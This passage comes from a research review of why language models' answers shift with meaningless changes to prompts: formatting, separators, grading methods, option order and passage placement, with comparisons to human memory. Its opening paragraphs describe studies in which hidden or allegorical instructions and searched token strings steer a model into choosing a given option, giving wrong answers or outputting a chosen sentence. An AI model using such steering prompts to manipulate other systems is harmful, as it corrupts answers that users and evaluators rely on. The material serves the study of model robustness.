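The same objection applies more strongly to prompts that made models give particular answers. On the science questions, one kind of prompt got Qwen3.5-27B to choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to always pick the first answer. The example that Batorski and colleagues print is a passage about breath in a cold cave, which includes the statement that when options appear, only the first one counts. The model was following an allegorical instruction. Gibberish prompts produced option A only 57% of the time, which suggests that the effect depended on the meaning of the words.

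Less obvious hints worked less well. Prompts meant to elicit prime numbers as answers to arithmetic problems required a result that could not be split up or arranged in rows. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime 15% of the time after these prompts and 66% of the time after a direct order. The three smaller models gave primes 13% to 17% of the time after either kind of prompt, so perhaps neither had much effect.

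The prompts meant to produce wrong answers have a similar problem. They made Qwen3.5-27B choose a wrong option on 72% of the science questions, but random guessing among the four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so a prompt that only confused the model could have had about the same result.

### Processing without a check for sense

The experiments suggest that a model extracts what it can from its input and continues from there. Duan and colleagues measured how much the vector at the last position changed when they removed each token of a garbled arithmetic problem. The words from the original problem generally had the largest effects, and most of the added tokens had small ones. This kind of filtering doesn't require a separate mechanism for gibberish, since attention may give unrelated tokens little weight.

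The models may also put some of the scattered words back in order. When Duan and colleagues used the logit lens to translate intermediate vectors into tokens, they found fragments in a more natural order than in the input, such as "Brandon" followed by "sold". They also report that the vectors for a garbled text and its original became more alike as the model read the question. Some of this increase in similarity would happen anyway, because both inputs end with the same question.

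A person given a string of random characters can decide it isn't a message and stop there. A language model has no separate step for this, because a forward pass produces probabilities for the next token whether the input is a sentence or noise. A model can still reply that a text makes no sense, and Cherepanova and Zou found that models typically do this when given random tokens. But this reply is one of many possible continuations, and it has to be more probable than the others. The search looks for the rare strings that make another continuation more probable.

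Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, so it is not very surprising that some of them lead the model to produce a given short sentence. Changing a single token usually stops such a string from working, which fits this explanation. Searching so many strings also makes the comparison with people less straightforward, because nobody can test millions of strings on the same reader and reset that reader's memory after each one.

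## Meaningless changes of formatting

A prompt does not need gibberish or irrelevant text to change a model's answers, because labels and punctuation can be enough. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested models with several layouts for multiple-choice questions. Here are three of them, with a simple question filled in:

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Question: Which planet is closest to the sun? | Which planet is closest to the sun? | Question: Which planet is closest to the sun? |
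| Options | A. Mars, B. Mercury, C. Venus, D. Earth | (A) Mars, (B) Mercury, (C) Venus, (D) Earth | 1. Mars, 2. Mercury, 3. Venus, 4. Earth |
| Last line | Answer with the letter only: | The correct option is | Answer (1-4): |

A reader would treat the three layouts as the same question, but Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, got 88% of the test questions right in layout 1, 82% in layout 2 and at most 60% in layout 3. This is format sensitivity, a change in a model's answers when a question's layout, labels or punctuation change but its meaning does not. Researchers disagree about how much of it is a failure of the models and how much comes from the grading method.

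### Colons, spaces and separators

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result. It uses rules to vary a prompt's capitalization, punctuation, spacing and list numbering while keeping the words the same, and measures the spread, or the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points.

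Single changes could have large effects:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Put "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

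The first of these tasks was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so with the colons the model must have strongly favored wrong labels.

These are selected examples. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, only 11% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more. The effects also followed no simple rule, since an extra space helped in one task and hurt in another. When the researchers made two changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected if the three accuracies (the original and the one after each change) came in random order.

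Later models were sensitive too. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 separators on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects:

| Model | Worst separator | Best separator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (new line) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) |
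| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) |

GPT-4o had the widest gap, but its average was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance between separators. The size of the effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models varied by only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

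### Is the grading at fault?

Most tests of this kind use automatic grading. In likelihood scoring, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, without using a written reply. In answer matching, a program searches the reply for an answer in the expected form and marks the reply wrong if it finds none. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that these methods produce much of the reported sensitivity, because they miss correct answers worded in another way.

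The researchers had GPT-4o write 12 versions of the prompts for each of six benchmarks, and tested seven models, four of them open. They graded the answers in the usual ways and also with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 prompts. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

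The ranking of the models also became more stable with the judge. Hua and colleagues ranked the four open models under each prompt and calculated the average correlation between these rankings, where 1 means that the order never changes. Using the judge raised this correlation from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, because the usual scoring program for these problems can recognize equivalent expressions. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, and human graders largely agreed with the original judge.

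This is strong evidence that test scores exaggerate format sensitivity. But on the multiple-choice tests, replacing likelihood scoring with a judge also lets the model write a reply, perhaps with some reasoning, before it settles on an answer. That could explain some of the improvement.

A stable average can also hide unstable answers. If a new layout makes a model miss five questions it previously got right and answer correctly five it previously missed, its score stays the same. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 prompts and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the differences.

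*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular question. A single phrasing was rarely best or worst for every question.

### Twenty-six ways to run the same test

The effect of formatting can look very large when a test mixes layout with grading, as Parupudi's experiment did. Parupudi tested 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion weights on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations combined four layouts with six orders of the options, and the other two used likelihood scoring. Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration, and even the steadiest model's score varied by more than 18 percentage points.

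To compare the causes, Parupudi started from layout 1 with the original order and a written answer, varied one thing at a time, and counted the questions that a model got right every time. These are the averages for the 12 models:

| What varied | Always answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Order of the options (6 versions) | 60% |
| Layout (4 versions) | 40% |
| Scoring method (3 versions) | 31% |
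| Everything (26 configurations) | 11% |

The scoring method had the largest effect even though it had the fewest versions. In this form of likelihood scoring, the model receives the question followed by "Answer:", but not the options. For an option with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the software calculates

score = [ln P(*t*₁) + ln P(*t*₂) + … + ln P(*t*ₙ)] / *n*

where each probability depends on the question and the option's earlier tokens. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The score therefore measures how natural an option sounds after the question, and a correct answer in unusual words can lose to a wrong one in common words, much as "owl" lost to "own" in the cipher. The model also can't compare the options. Many questions make little sense without them, such as those with the option "none of the above", and a person who had to answer without seeing them would do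 worse too. The drop under likelihood scoring is therefore not a response to a meaningless change.

Without the two likelihood configurations, Gemma 4 31B's scores still range from 89% to 52% or less. The low scores come from layout 3, which numbers the options. The top-scoring model also changed with the layout. Gemma 4 31B came first in all six orders of layout 1 and of layout 2, and Qwen3 14B came first in all six orders of layout 3.

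Even this comparison partly reflects how the replies were graded. The models could write only eight tokens, and the grading program counted a reply as wrong if it found no label. Layout 1 includes an instruction to give only the letter, while layout 3 has no such instruction. A model that began "The planet closest to the sun is" would run out of tokens before it reached a number. All 12 models scored below 63% in layout 3, although five of them reached 80% in layout 1. A drop in every model would make sense if the missing instruction mattered more than the change from letters to numbers. Parupudi did not separate unreadable replies from wrong ones in these scores.

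### Unreadable answers and wrong answers

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, did separate them, in 140,000 replies from four models. The prompts asked for the answer in five forms, including plain text, labeled lines and JSON, a standard notation for data. For each model, Mehta measured how much accuracy varied between the forms, and how much the share of readable replies varied:

| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable replies |
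|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

When asked for JSON, Microsoft's Phi-4 started 85.3% of its replies with code-block markers, despite an instruction not to use such markup. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of these replies and marked 0.7% of them correct. These results are very little evidence of whether Phi-4 knew the answers. Qwen2.5 72B nearly always gave a readable reply, and its accuracy hardly changed.

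These forms are not entirely equivalent, because each asks for a different output. One asks for reasoning before the answer, which is hard to fit into the 24-token limit. But a person who knew both the answer and JSON would have followed the markup instruction, so Phi-4's failure is a real change in its behavior, even if it isn't a loss of knowledge.

Models can also misread a template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems. The prompt showed where the answer should go by putting the word "ANSWER" in a box. Sometimes a model copied the box with "ANSWER" still inside instead of filling in its result. The reply then contained no answer, so a better grader could not have recovered one.

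### Links between layout and task

A model can also fail to use what it knows when the layout does not suit the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two formats on 22 models. One listed the options with letters and compared the probabilities of the letters. The other left the options out of the prompt and scored each as a continuation, as Parupudi's likelihood configurations did. The average accuracies without worked examples included:

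| Test | Lettered options | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (how to do everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

The first two rows are easy to understand, since exam questions often depend on their options. The HellaSwag result is odder, because a person who can tell which ending fits can also give its letter. With lettered options, the prompt contained the passage and all four endings, but the models did only somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing. When the software scored the endings as continuations, the models gave the right one the highest score twice as often as they had picked its letter.

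The researchers suggest that this comes from training on next-token prediction, which gives models much more practice in continuing a passage than in naming the letter of its best continuation. Worked examples in the prompt helped the models partly learn the unfamiliar format and narrowed the gaps, but even ten examples did not always close them. The researchers also tried to choose the better format for each question. Rules based on people's ideas about grammar did not help consistently, but a classifier trained on the models' successes did, so the links between format and task are regular but hard for people to guess.

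Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt's format, including details such as colons and spaces, leaves a clear trace inside the model. A classifier could tell which of ten formats a prompt had from the vector that Llama 2 7B uses to produce the first token of its answer, with at least 98% accuracy on every task tested. A model could represent the format and still ignore it when choosing an answer. But tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart from just two numbers derived from the vector tended to have larger spreads in accuracy across formats (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.56).

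Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain the effect with a bound. Suppose that two prompts with the same meaning produce the vectors *h*₀ and *h*₁ at some layer, and that *g* is the gradient, which describes how strongly the log probability of the right answer responds to small changes in *h*₀. When the vectors are close together,

|ln P(answer | *h*₁) − ln P(answer | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖*g*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

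approximately. If a model brought equivalent prompts together, the right side would shrink and the two answers would have to agree. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors instead grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers.

The argument is incomplete, because a high upper limit allows a large difference in the answers but does not produce one. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because the classifier's vectors were all scaled to length 1, which makes a distance of 70 impossible. When Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to be equal at one layer, the answers became more alike. This is expected, since later layers that receive the same vector will tend to give the same answer, and it doesn't show why the vectors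 separate.

Changing the separator may make it harder for a model to find the right place in the prompt. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of keys and values and asked it to look up one key. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Using a new line instead of a space raised the measured influence of the right key by 25%. Telling the models which separator the prompt used also helped. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, although the added line also said that multiple-choice questions with answers would follow, which may explain some of the gain.

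### Training on several formats

Evidence is mixed on whether more variety in training helps, as it should if unfamiliar formats cause trouble. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on data with randomly varied separators, and it became no less sensitive. They suspect this was because the training data contained no prompts with worked examples.

A larger change in the training data worked better. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model counted as solving a question in one form if it got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model, solved 12.1% of the test questions in all four forms before training and 19.6% after training on all four. The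 variety of forms mattered, not just the amount of training, because a control model that received only extra multiple-choice training got better at multiple choice but still solved only 12.1% in all four forms.

Format sensitivity explains only part of the low scores, because some forms are harder than others for people too. Before training, GLM4-9B answered only 24.8% of the questions in fill-in-the-blank form, so it could not have solved more than that in all four forms. Of the questions it could answer in that form, it solved about half in every form before training and about 60% afterwards, a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest. Size also helped, as the version with 32 billion weights solved 26.0% of the questions in all four forms without special training.

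Sadrieh's thesis suggests why ordinary training on several phrasings of a question may not make answers consistent. Each phrasing produces its own set of proposed changes to the weights, and for 57% of the weights, the changes from at least two phrasings were in opposite directions. If, for example, the proposed changes to a weight from three phrasings are +3, +2 and −1, ordinary training averages them to about +1.3. Sadrieh adapted a method that drops the minority direction and averages the rest, which gives +2.5.

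In models where training could change all the weights, this method and a related one nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods that Sadrieh tested, including plain training on several phrasings, raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation. So a model can improve on average at every phrasing and still answer a particular question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another.

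## The order of answer options and of the parts of a prompt

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, even though the question's wording and layout stay the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model, which was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model correctly answered A when heat was listed first, but it also answered A when the first option was electrical, solar or light. In those three versions, it gave "heat" a probability of 32% to 44%, but gave option A a higher one.

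### Moving the right answer

The best-known figures are also the easiest to misread. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the orders that would make a model score as high or as low as possible. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. Three of them show the range:

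| Questions | GPT-4: worst, original, best order | InstructGPT: worst, original, best order |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 84%, 92%, 97% | 25%, 64%, 99% |
| Common sense | 72%, 84%, 95% | 48%, 72%, 91% |
| Abstract algebra | 27%, 57%, 80% | 2%, 33%, 72% |

The gap between scores with the best and worst orders ranged from 13 to about 75 points. The researchers chose these orders knowing the right answers, so random shuffling would produce a much smaller gap. A model that always answered A would score 100% with the best orders and 0% with the worst, but about 25% if the four options were shuffled randomly.

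Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used a simpler test. They moved every right answer in a set of exam questions to the same letter and reported the results for six models, including these three:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
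| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama did best when the correct answers were placed at A, Falcon at D and GPT-3.5 at C. Different sizes of Llama learned from the same text but showed no consistent pattern, so the training text alone does not explain which letter a model favors. Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Zheng and colleagues scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the letters, and *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that this method makes chat models look less robust than their written answers do.

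### A preference for a letter or for a place

A model that favors option A could be favoring the letter or the first position in the list. Zheng and colleagues tested which it was in GPT-3.5 by measuring how much the model's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. With normal labels, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 points when they scrambled the labels, so that the options might run B, D, A, C and a letter no longer indicated a position. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option. GPT-3.5's bias was therefore mostly toward letters rather than positions.

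The pattern was less clear in other models. Without labels, Llama 30B still had a marked preference for certain positions, and the variation in Llama 2 70B rose slightly on two of the three tests. For the open models, removing the labels also meant scoring whole options instead of letters, so these results reflect both changes.

Labels can even reduce a model's preference for a particular position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the right answer. When the options had labels, Llama models favored A, while Qwen and DeepSeek models favored B. Removing the labels made models put the right answer first more often. But writing a question is a different task from answering one, and a person writing four options might also start with the right one.

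### When two options are close

A small preference for a letter matters only if the options are nearly tied. Zheng and colleagues model a model's choice as a product:

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × score of the option at that letter

Suppose two options have scores of 0.55 and 0.45, and the model weights A by 0.6 and B by 0.4, whichever option is in each place. If the better option is at A, multiplying scores by weights gives 0.33 for A and 0.18 for B. If the options swap places, the products are 0.27 for A and 0.22 for B, so the model answers A both times. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it would choose the better option in either order.

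Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had proposed much the same explanation. One of their order-sensitive questions asked what most items in shops are even when on sale, and the options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". The models also agreed, for over 94% of the sensitive questions, that more than one option could well be right. The researchers don't give the figure for the other questions, so it is hard to say how much this result means.

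Ok and colleagues provide better evidence from 41 open models and 12 sets of questions. They rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter, then compared questions where the model's choice changed with questions where it did not. In a typical case, if you pick one question of each kind at random, the one where the choice changed has the smaller gap in probability between its top two options 85% of the time. The pattern also held, more weakly, among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers do not establish the internal mechanism.

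They also show that a common measure of bias, the unevenness with which a model's answers fall on the letters, combines two quantities:

unevenness = share of questions whose answer changes × lean of those questions towards certain letters

When the options are rotated through every letter, a model that keeps choosing the same option chooses each letter once, so that question doesn't contribute to the bias score. A model that changes 40% of its answers and slightly favors one letter can therefore have the same score as a model that changes 10% and strongly favors one.

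Zheng and colleagues' method for correcting this bias estimates a model's preference for each letter from a few questions and divides it out. Across the open models, this cut the effect of moving all the right answers to one letter from 16.7 points to 9.6, but answers changed just as often as before. If each model had one fixed preference for each letter, as in the example above, removing it exactly would have made the answers agree. The changes could come from errors in the estimate or from preferences that vary with the question. Combining each order with its reverse stopped many answers from changing, but about two in five of those settled on a wrong option.

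### Shuffled options in recent models

Commercial models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a test of order needs a control. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 exam questions, then asked them again in the same order and in different orders:

| Model | Changed when repeated | Changed when reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
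| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only for GPT-6 Luna was the difference statistically clear. Without the repeats, a reader might have blamed the order for all of the changes.

The same caution applies to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which shuffled the answer options of 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test. GPT-5 went from right to wrong or the reverse on 5 of them. Two small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so on 25% and 30%, about equally often in each direction, and neither favored a particular letter. Even when the order stayed the same, they gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half of the questions, so much of their inconsistency was probably random.

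A model can still prefer an option for its position when there is no right answer to override that preference. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five policies in an escalating crisis in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. As with formatting, averages can hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that using a fixed order made the measured rate of declining to answer wrong by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions, the position of the options determined whether the model declined.

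### A passage before or after the question

Order also matters for other parts of a prompt. In *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had to pick the most relevant from a set of passages. Its score fell from 0.49 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the passages were shuffled. The effect is much larger when a reading test puts the passage last. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on four sets of reading questions. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options to 54.5% when it came after them. The loss was 6 to 7 points for short passages and 21 to 25 points for longer ones.

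Ok and Lee tested three explanations. The first was **an unfamiliar format**, since training text may contain more questions that follow a passage than questions that precede one. If chat training were the source, chat models should show a larger gap than the models they were built from, but the gaps were similar, at 14.1 and 14.7 points. Adding five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results are evidence against a lack of practice that a few examples could fix, but the gap could still come from a habit learned in pretraining, which both kinds of model share.

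Another possible explanation, that the models forgot the options while reading the passage that came after them, seems unlikely. When the researchers asked for the text of each option, the models reproduced it exactly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% of the time with the passage first.

That left **causal attention**. When the options come first, their vectors can't draw on the passage. Models without this restriction should have no gap, and Ok and Lee compared several:

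| Model | How it reads the prompt | Loss with the passage last |
|---|---|---|
| 21 standard models | Left to right | 14.7 points |
| FalconMamba 7B (two versions) | Left to right, without attention | 18.2 and 18.7 points |
| Flan-T5 (four sizes) | Both directions | 2.3 points |
| Dream 7B (two versions) | Both directions | −0.4 and 1.5 points |
| BERT and similar models | Both directions | 0.0 points |

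The last row tells us nothing about the effect of order, because BERT and its relatives scored 21% to 24% in both orders, no better than guessing among four options. Flan-T5 and Dream are more informative. Dream, a diffusion model, got nearly 80% of the questions right in both orders. The FalconMamba result shows that the problem is reading from left to right, not attention itself, since FalconMamba carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention.

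### Cutting and restoring the connection

Models that read in both directions also differ from other models in training, so experiments within a single model are a better test. Ok and Lee kept the passage first but zeroed the attention from the options to the passage. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.

This looks like strong support, but 42.5% is well below the 54.5% that the models scored with the passage last, so the block did more than reproduce the effect of the order. The results for individual models show where the extra damage arose:

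| Family | Average loss from moving the passage | Average loss from blocking attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 13.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Gemma (4 models) | 14.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Qwen (11 models) | 15.7 points | 40.1 points |

The paper's text gives losses of 25 to 28 points for all three families, which doesn't match its results by model. In Llama and Gemma, the block lowered accuracy about as much as moving the passage did, as the explanation predicts. But many of the Qwen models did no better than guessing with the block. One got 98% of a set of science questions right with the passage first, 93% with the passage last, and 25% with the block. Lack of access to the passage can't explain that result, so the block must have disrupted the model in some other way.

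The researchers then restored the connection in prompts with the passage last, by replacing the options' vectors with those from a run in which the passage came first. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average, although the Llama models did not benefit. Repeating the options after the passage, which requires no access to the model's internals, raised accuracy by 8.2 points, to 62.8%.

Repeating the whole prompt has a similar effect, because every part of the second copy can attend to all of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried this on seven commercial models that had to answer without reasoning. Repetition clearly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and clearly reduced it in none, and it helped more when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra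 length doesn't explain the gain.

### Why the last token does not repair the damage

The token that produces the answer comes last, so it can attend to both the passage and the options in either order, but it cannot change their vectors. When the options precede the passage, their vectors are the same whatever the passage contains. Suppose the passage mentions that a shop closes at six, and option B is "at six". If the passage came first, the vector for option B can already encode that the passage supports it, and the last token only has to find the supported option. If the options came first, the vector for option B cannot encode this. Ok and Lee conclude that the model then has to match the options with the passage in a single step at the end.

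This does not quite follow, because the model can use the options as it reads the passage. When it reaches "six" in the passage, it could record there that the word matches option B. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) found something similar. When a question comes before a list of items, a model marks the matching items as it reads them and later uses the marks. Ok and Lee also note that a good enough final step could make up for the information about the passage that the options' vectors lack. Causal attention thus blocks one way of finding the answer, and the models use the others poorly, perhaps because they had little practice in training.

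*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) points to a different weakness in models that read images. Four of the five models tested did worse when the question came before the image, even though the question did shape how the model represented the image. In the model examined most closely, blocking the answer's direct attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last but had no effect when it came first, so the model was hardly drawing on the distant question directly when it answered. Repeating the options or the question would help under either explanation. Replacing the options' vectors is a better test of which is right because it leaves the options where they are, and it recovered 6.0 of the 14.7 points.

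A chain of thought gives the model more steps after the whole prompt, in which it can compare each option with the passage. In the 21 open models, it reduced the gap to 7.5 points, but accuracy was lower in both orders than with direct scoring, and the gap shrank because the passage-first score fell further. The scoring method also changed, so the levels are not strictly comparable. The benefit was clearer in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.9% with the passage first and from 75.5% to 90.9% with the passage last, reducing the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0.

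### What causal attention leaves unexplained

Causal attention lets later options in a list draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. This is true of both Llama 30B and Falcon, so it can't explain why one model prefers A and another D. It also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 kept preferring certain letters when those letters moved to other positions in the list.

One of Ok and Lee's results has the same problem. Putting the passage last lowered scores by 22.4 points when the right answer was A, but by only 9.9 when it was D. They suggest that the drop is smaller for D because D is closest to the passage, but causal attention hides the passage from all four options equally. Distance might have a separate effect. Or the models may prefer D when they can't use the passage well, which would be the kind of option preference that Zheng and colleagues studied.

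Order can still affect diffusion models, even though they read in both directions. *Where to Place the Query?* (2026) moved the question around among the worked examples in their prompts. The models did best on grade-school arithmetic with the question at the end, but on Sudoku the start was the best of the fixed positions tested. Attention was strongest between the question and the examples next to it, so moving the question changed which examples had the most influence.

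## How people do on the same tasks

Calling these errors inhuman makes a claim about people, but most of the studies behind it tested only models. Psychologists have studied similar tasks for decades and found that people make milder versions of several of the errors. The resemblance can be superficial, so it matters how large the human effect is, whether more time and attention remove it, and whether the person can notice the mistake. Schneier and Sanders observe that human mistakes vary with tiredness and distraction, which don't affect models.

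### Word pairs and the alphabet

People and models are fairly easy to compare on the reversal curse, because psychologists have often taught people pairs of words and then asked for either one. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, Kahana (2002) had 15 students read lists of 12 word pairs aloud, always from left to right. After an unrelated task, he gave them one word of each pair and asked for the other. They succeeded 56.9% of the time when given the first word and 56.5% when given the second. GPT-3, by contrast, almost never recalled the facts about invented celebrities in reverse.

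Equal averages do not prove that a pair is a single memory, since a person could store two separate links of about the same strength. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice and measured how well success on the first test predicted success on the second, using a statistic called Yule's Q:

Q = (both × neither − first only × second only) / (both × neither + first only × second only)

The four terms count the pairs that a person recalled on both tests, on neither, on the first only and on the second only. If someone recalls 50 of 100 pairs both times, 40 neither time, and 5 on each test alone, Q is 1,975/2,025, or about 0.98. If the two directions were independent memories, Q should be about 0 when the second test reversed the direction. The students averaged 0.91 when the direction was reversed and 0.88 when it stayed the same. Some pairs get more attention than others, which raises both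 figures, so the important point is that they are nearly equal. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the opposite in language models, which seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately.

The result is different for words that are already related. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, taught people 60 word pairs, half of them related, such as "hunter" and "forest", and half unrelated, such as "baker" and "mountain". They tested every pair up to eight times, switching direction each time and showing the right answer after each attempt. Scores on the unrelated pairs rose with every test, but scores on the related pairs rose only between tests in the same direction, so practice at recalling "forest" from "hunter" did not help people recall "hunter" from "forest". This looks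 more like two separate entries, one for each direction, as in a model. But people did about as well on the first reversed test as on the test before it, so they had no trouble with the reverse direction.

People may learn the reverse of a pair even when it hurts their performance. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught people to choose a particular color pattern after seeing a particular object. When that pattern later served as the cue, the object was a wrong answer. People were still drawn to it, and they did worse on these trials than on trials where the wrong option had not been paired with the cue. The effect survived a one-second gap between the cue and the options, which rules out people having learned both directions just from seeing the pictures together. In an earlier version of the experiment, 12 people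 showed the effect and four pigeons did not. Animals in general rarely reverse what they have learned, so this failure distinguishes language models from people but not from other animals.

These experiments match the reversal curse imperfectly because they tested memories that were only minutes old. A model would have the list of word pairs in its context, and models can also reverse facts in their context. People's older knowledge is a better comparison with a model's weights, and it is less symmetrical. Popov and colleagues mention that "bellhop" readily makes people think of "hotel", but the reverse seldom happens. A film fan who could name Tom Cruise's mother might well fail to recall who she is on hearing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

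Another reason models do not learn to reverse statements in general may be that reversing a statement in ordinary language can change its meaning. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that "a mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different when the two illnesses are swapped. But people have read the same kind of language and can still reverse a statement about somebody's mother.

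People come closest to the reversal curse with long sequences. Most people can say the alphabet quickly forwards but only haltingly backwards, and few could sing a song from the last word to the first. Kahana reports that even when people can recall a list of unrelated words in any order, they are about twice as likely to follow a word with the one after it as with the one before it. People are also slower to recall short lists backwards, and the timing suggests that they silently run through the list forwards several times. They can find the letter before "q" this way because everyone knows where the alphabet starts, but the method is much less useful for finding a celebrity from a parent's name.

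People show something like the reversal curse for sequences, and perhaps a weak form of it for old facts. But no experiment has found people who learned 30 facts well in one direction and then did no better than chance when tested in the other.

### Letters that readers overlook

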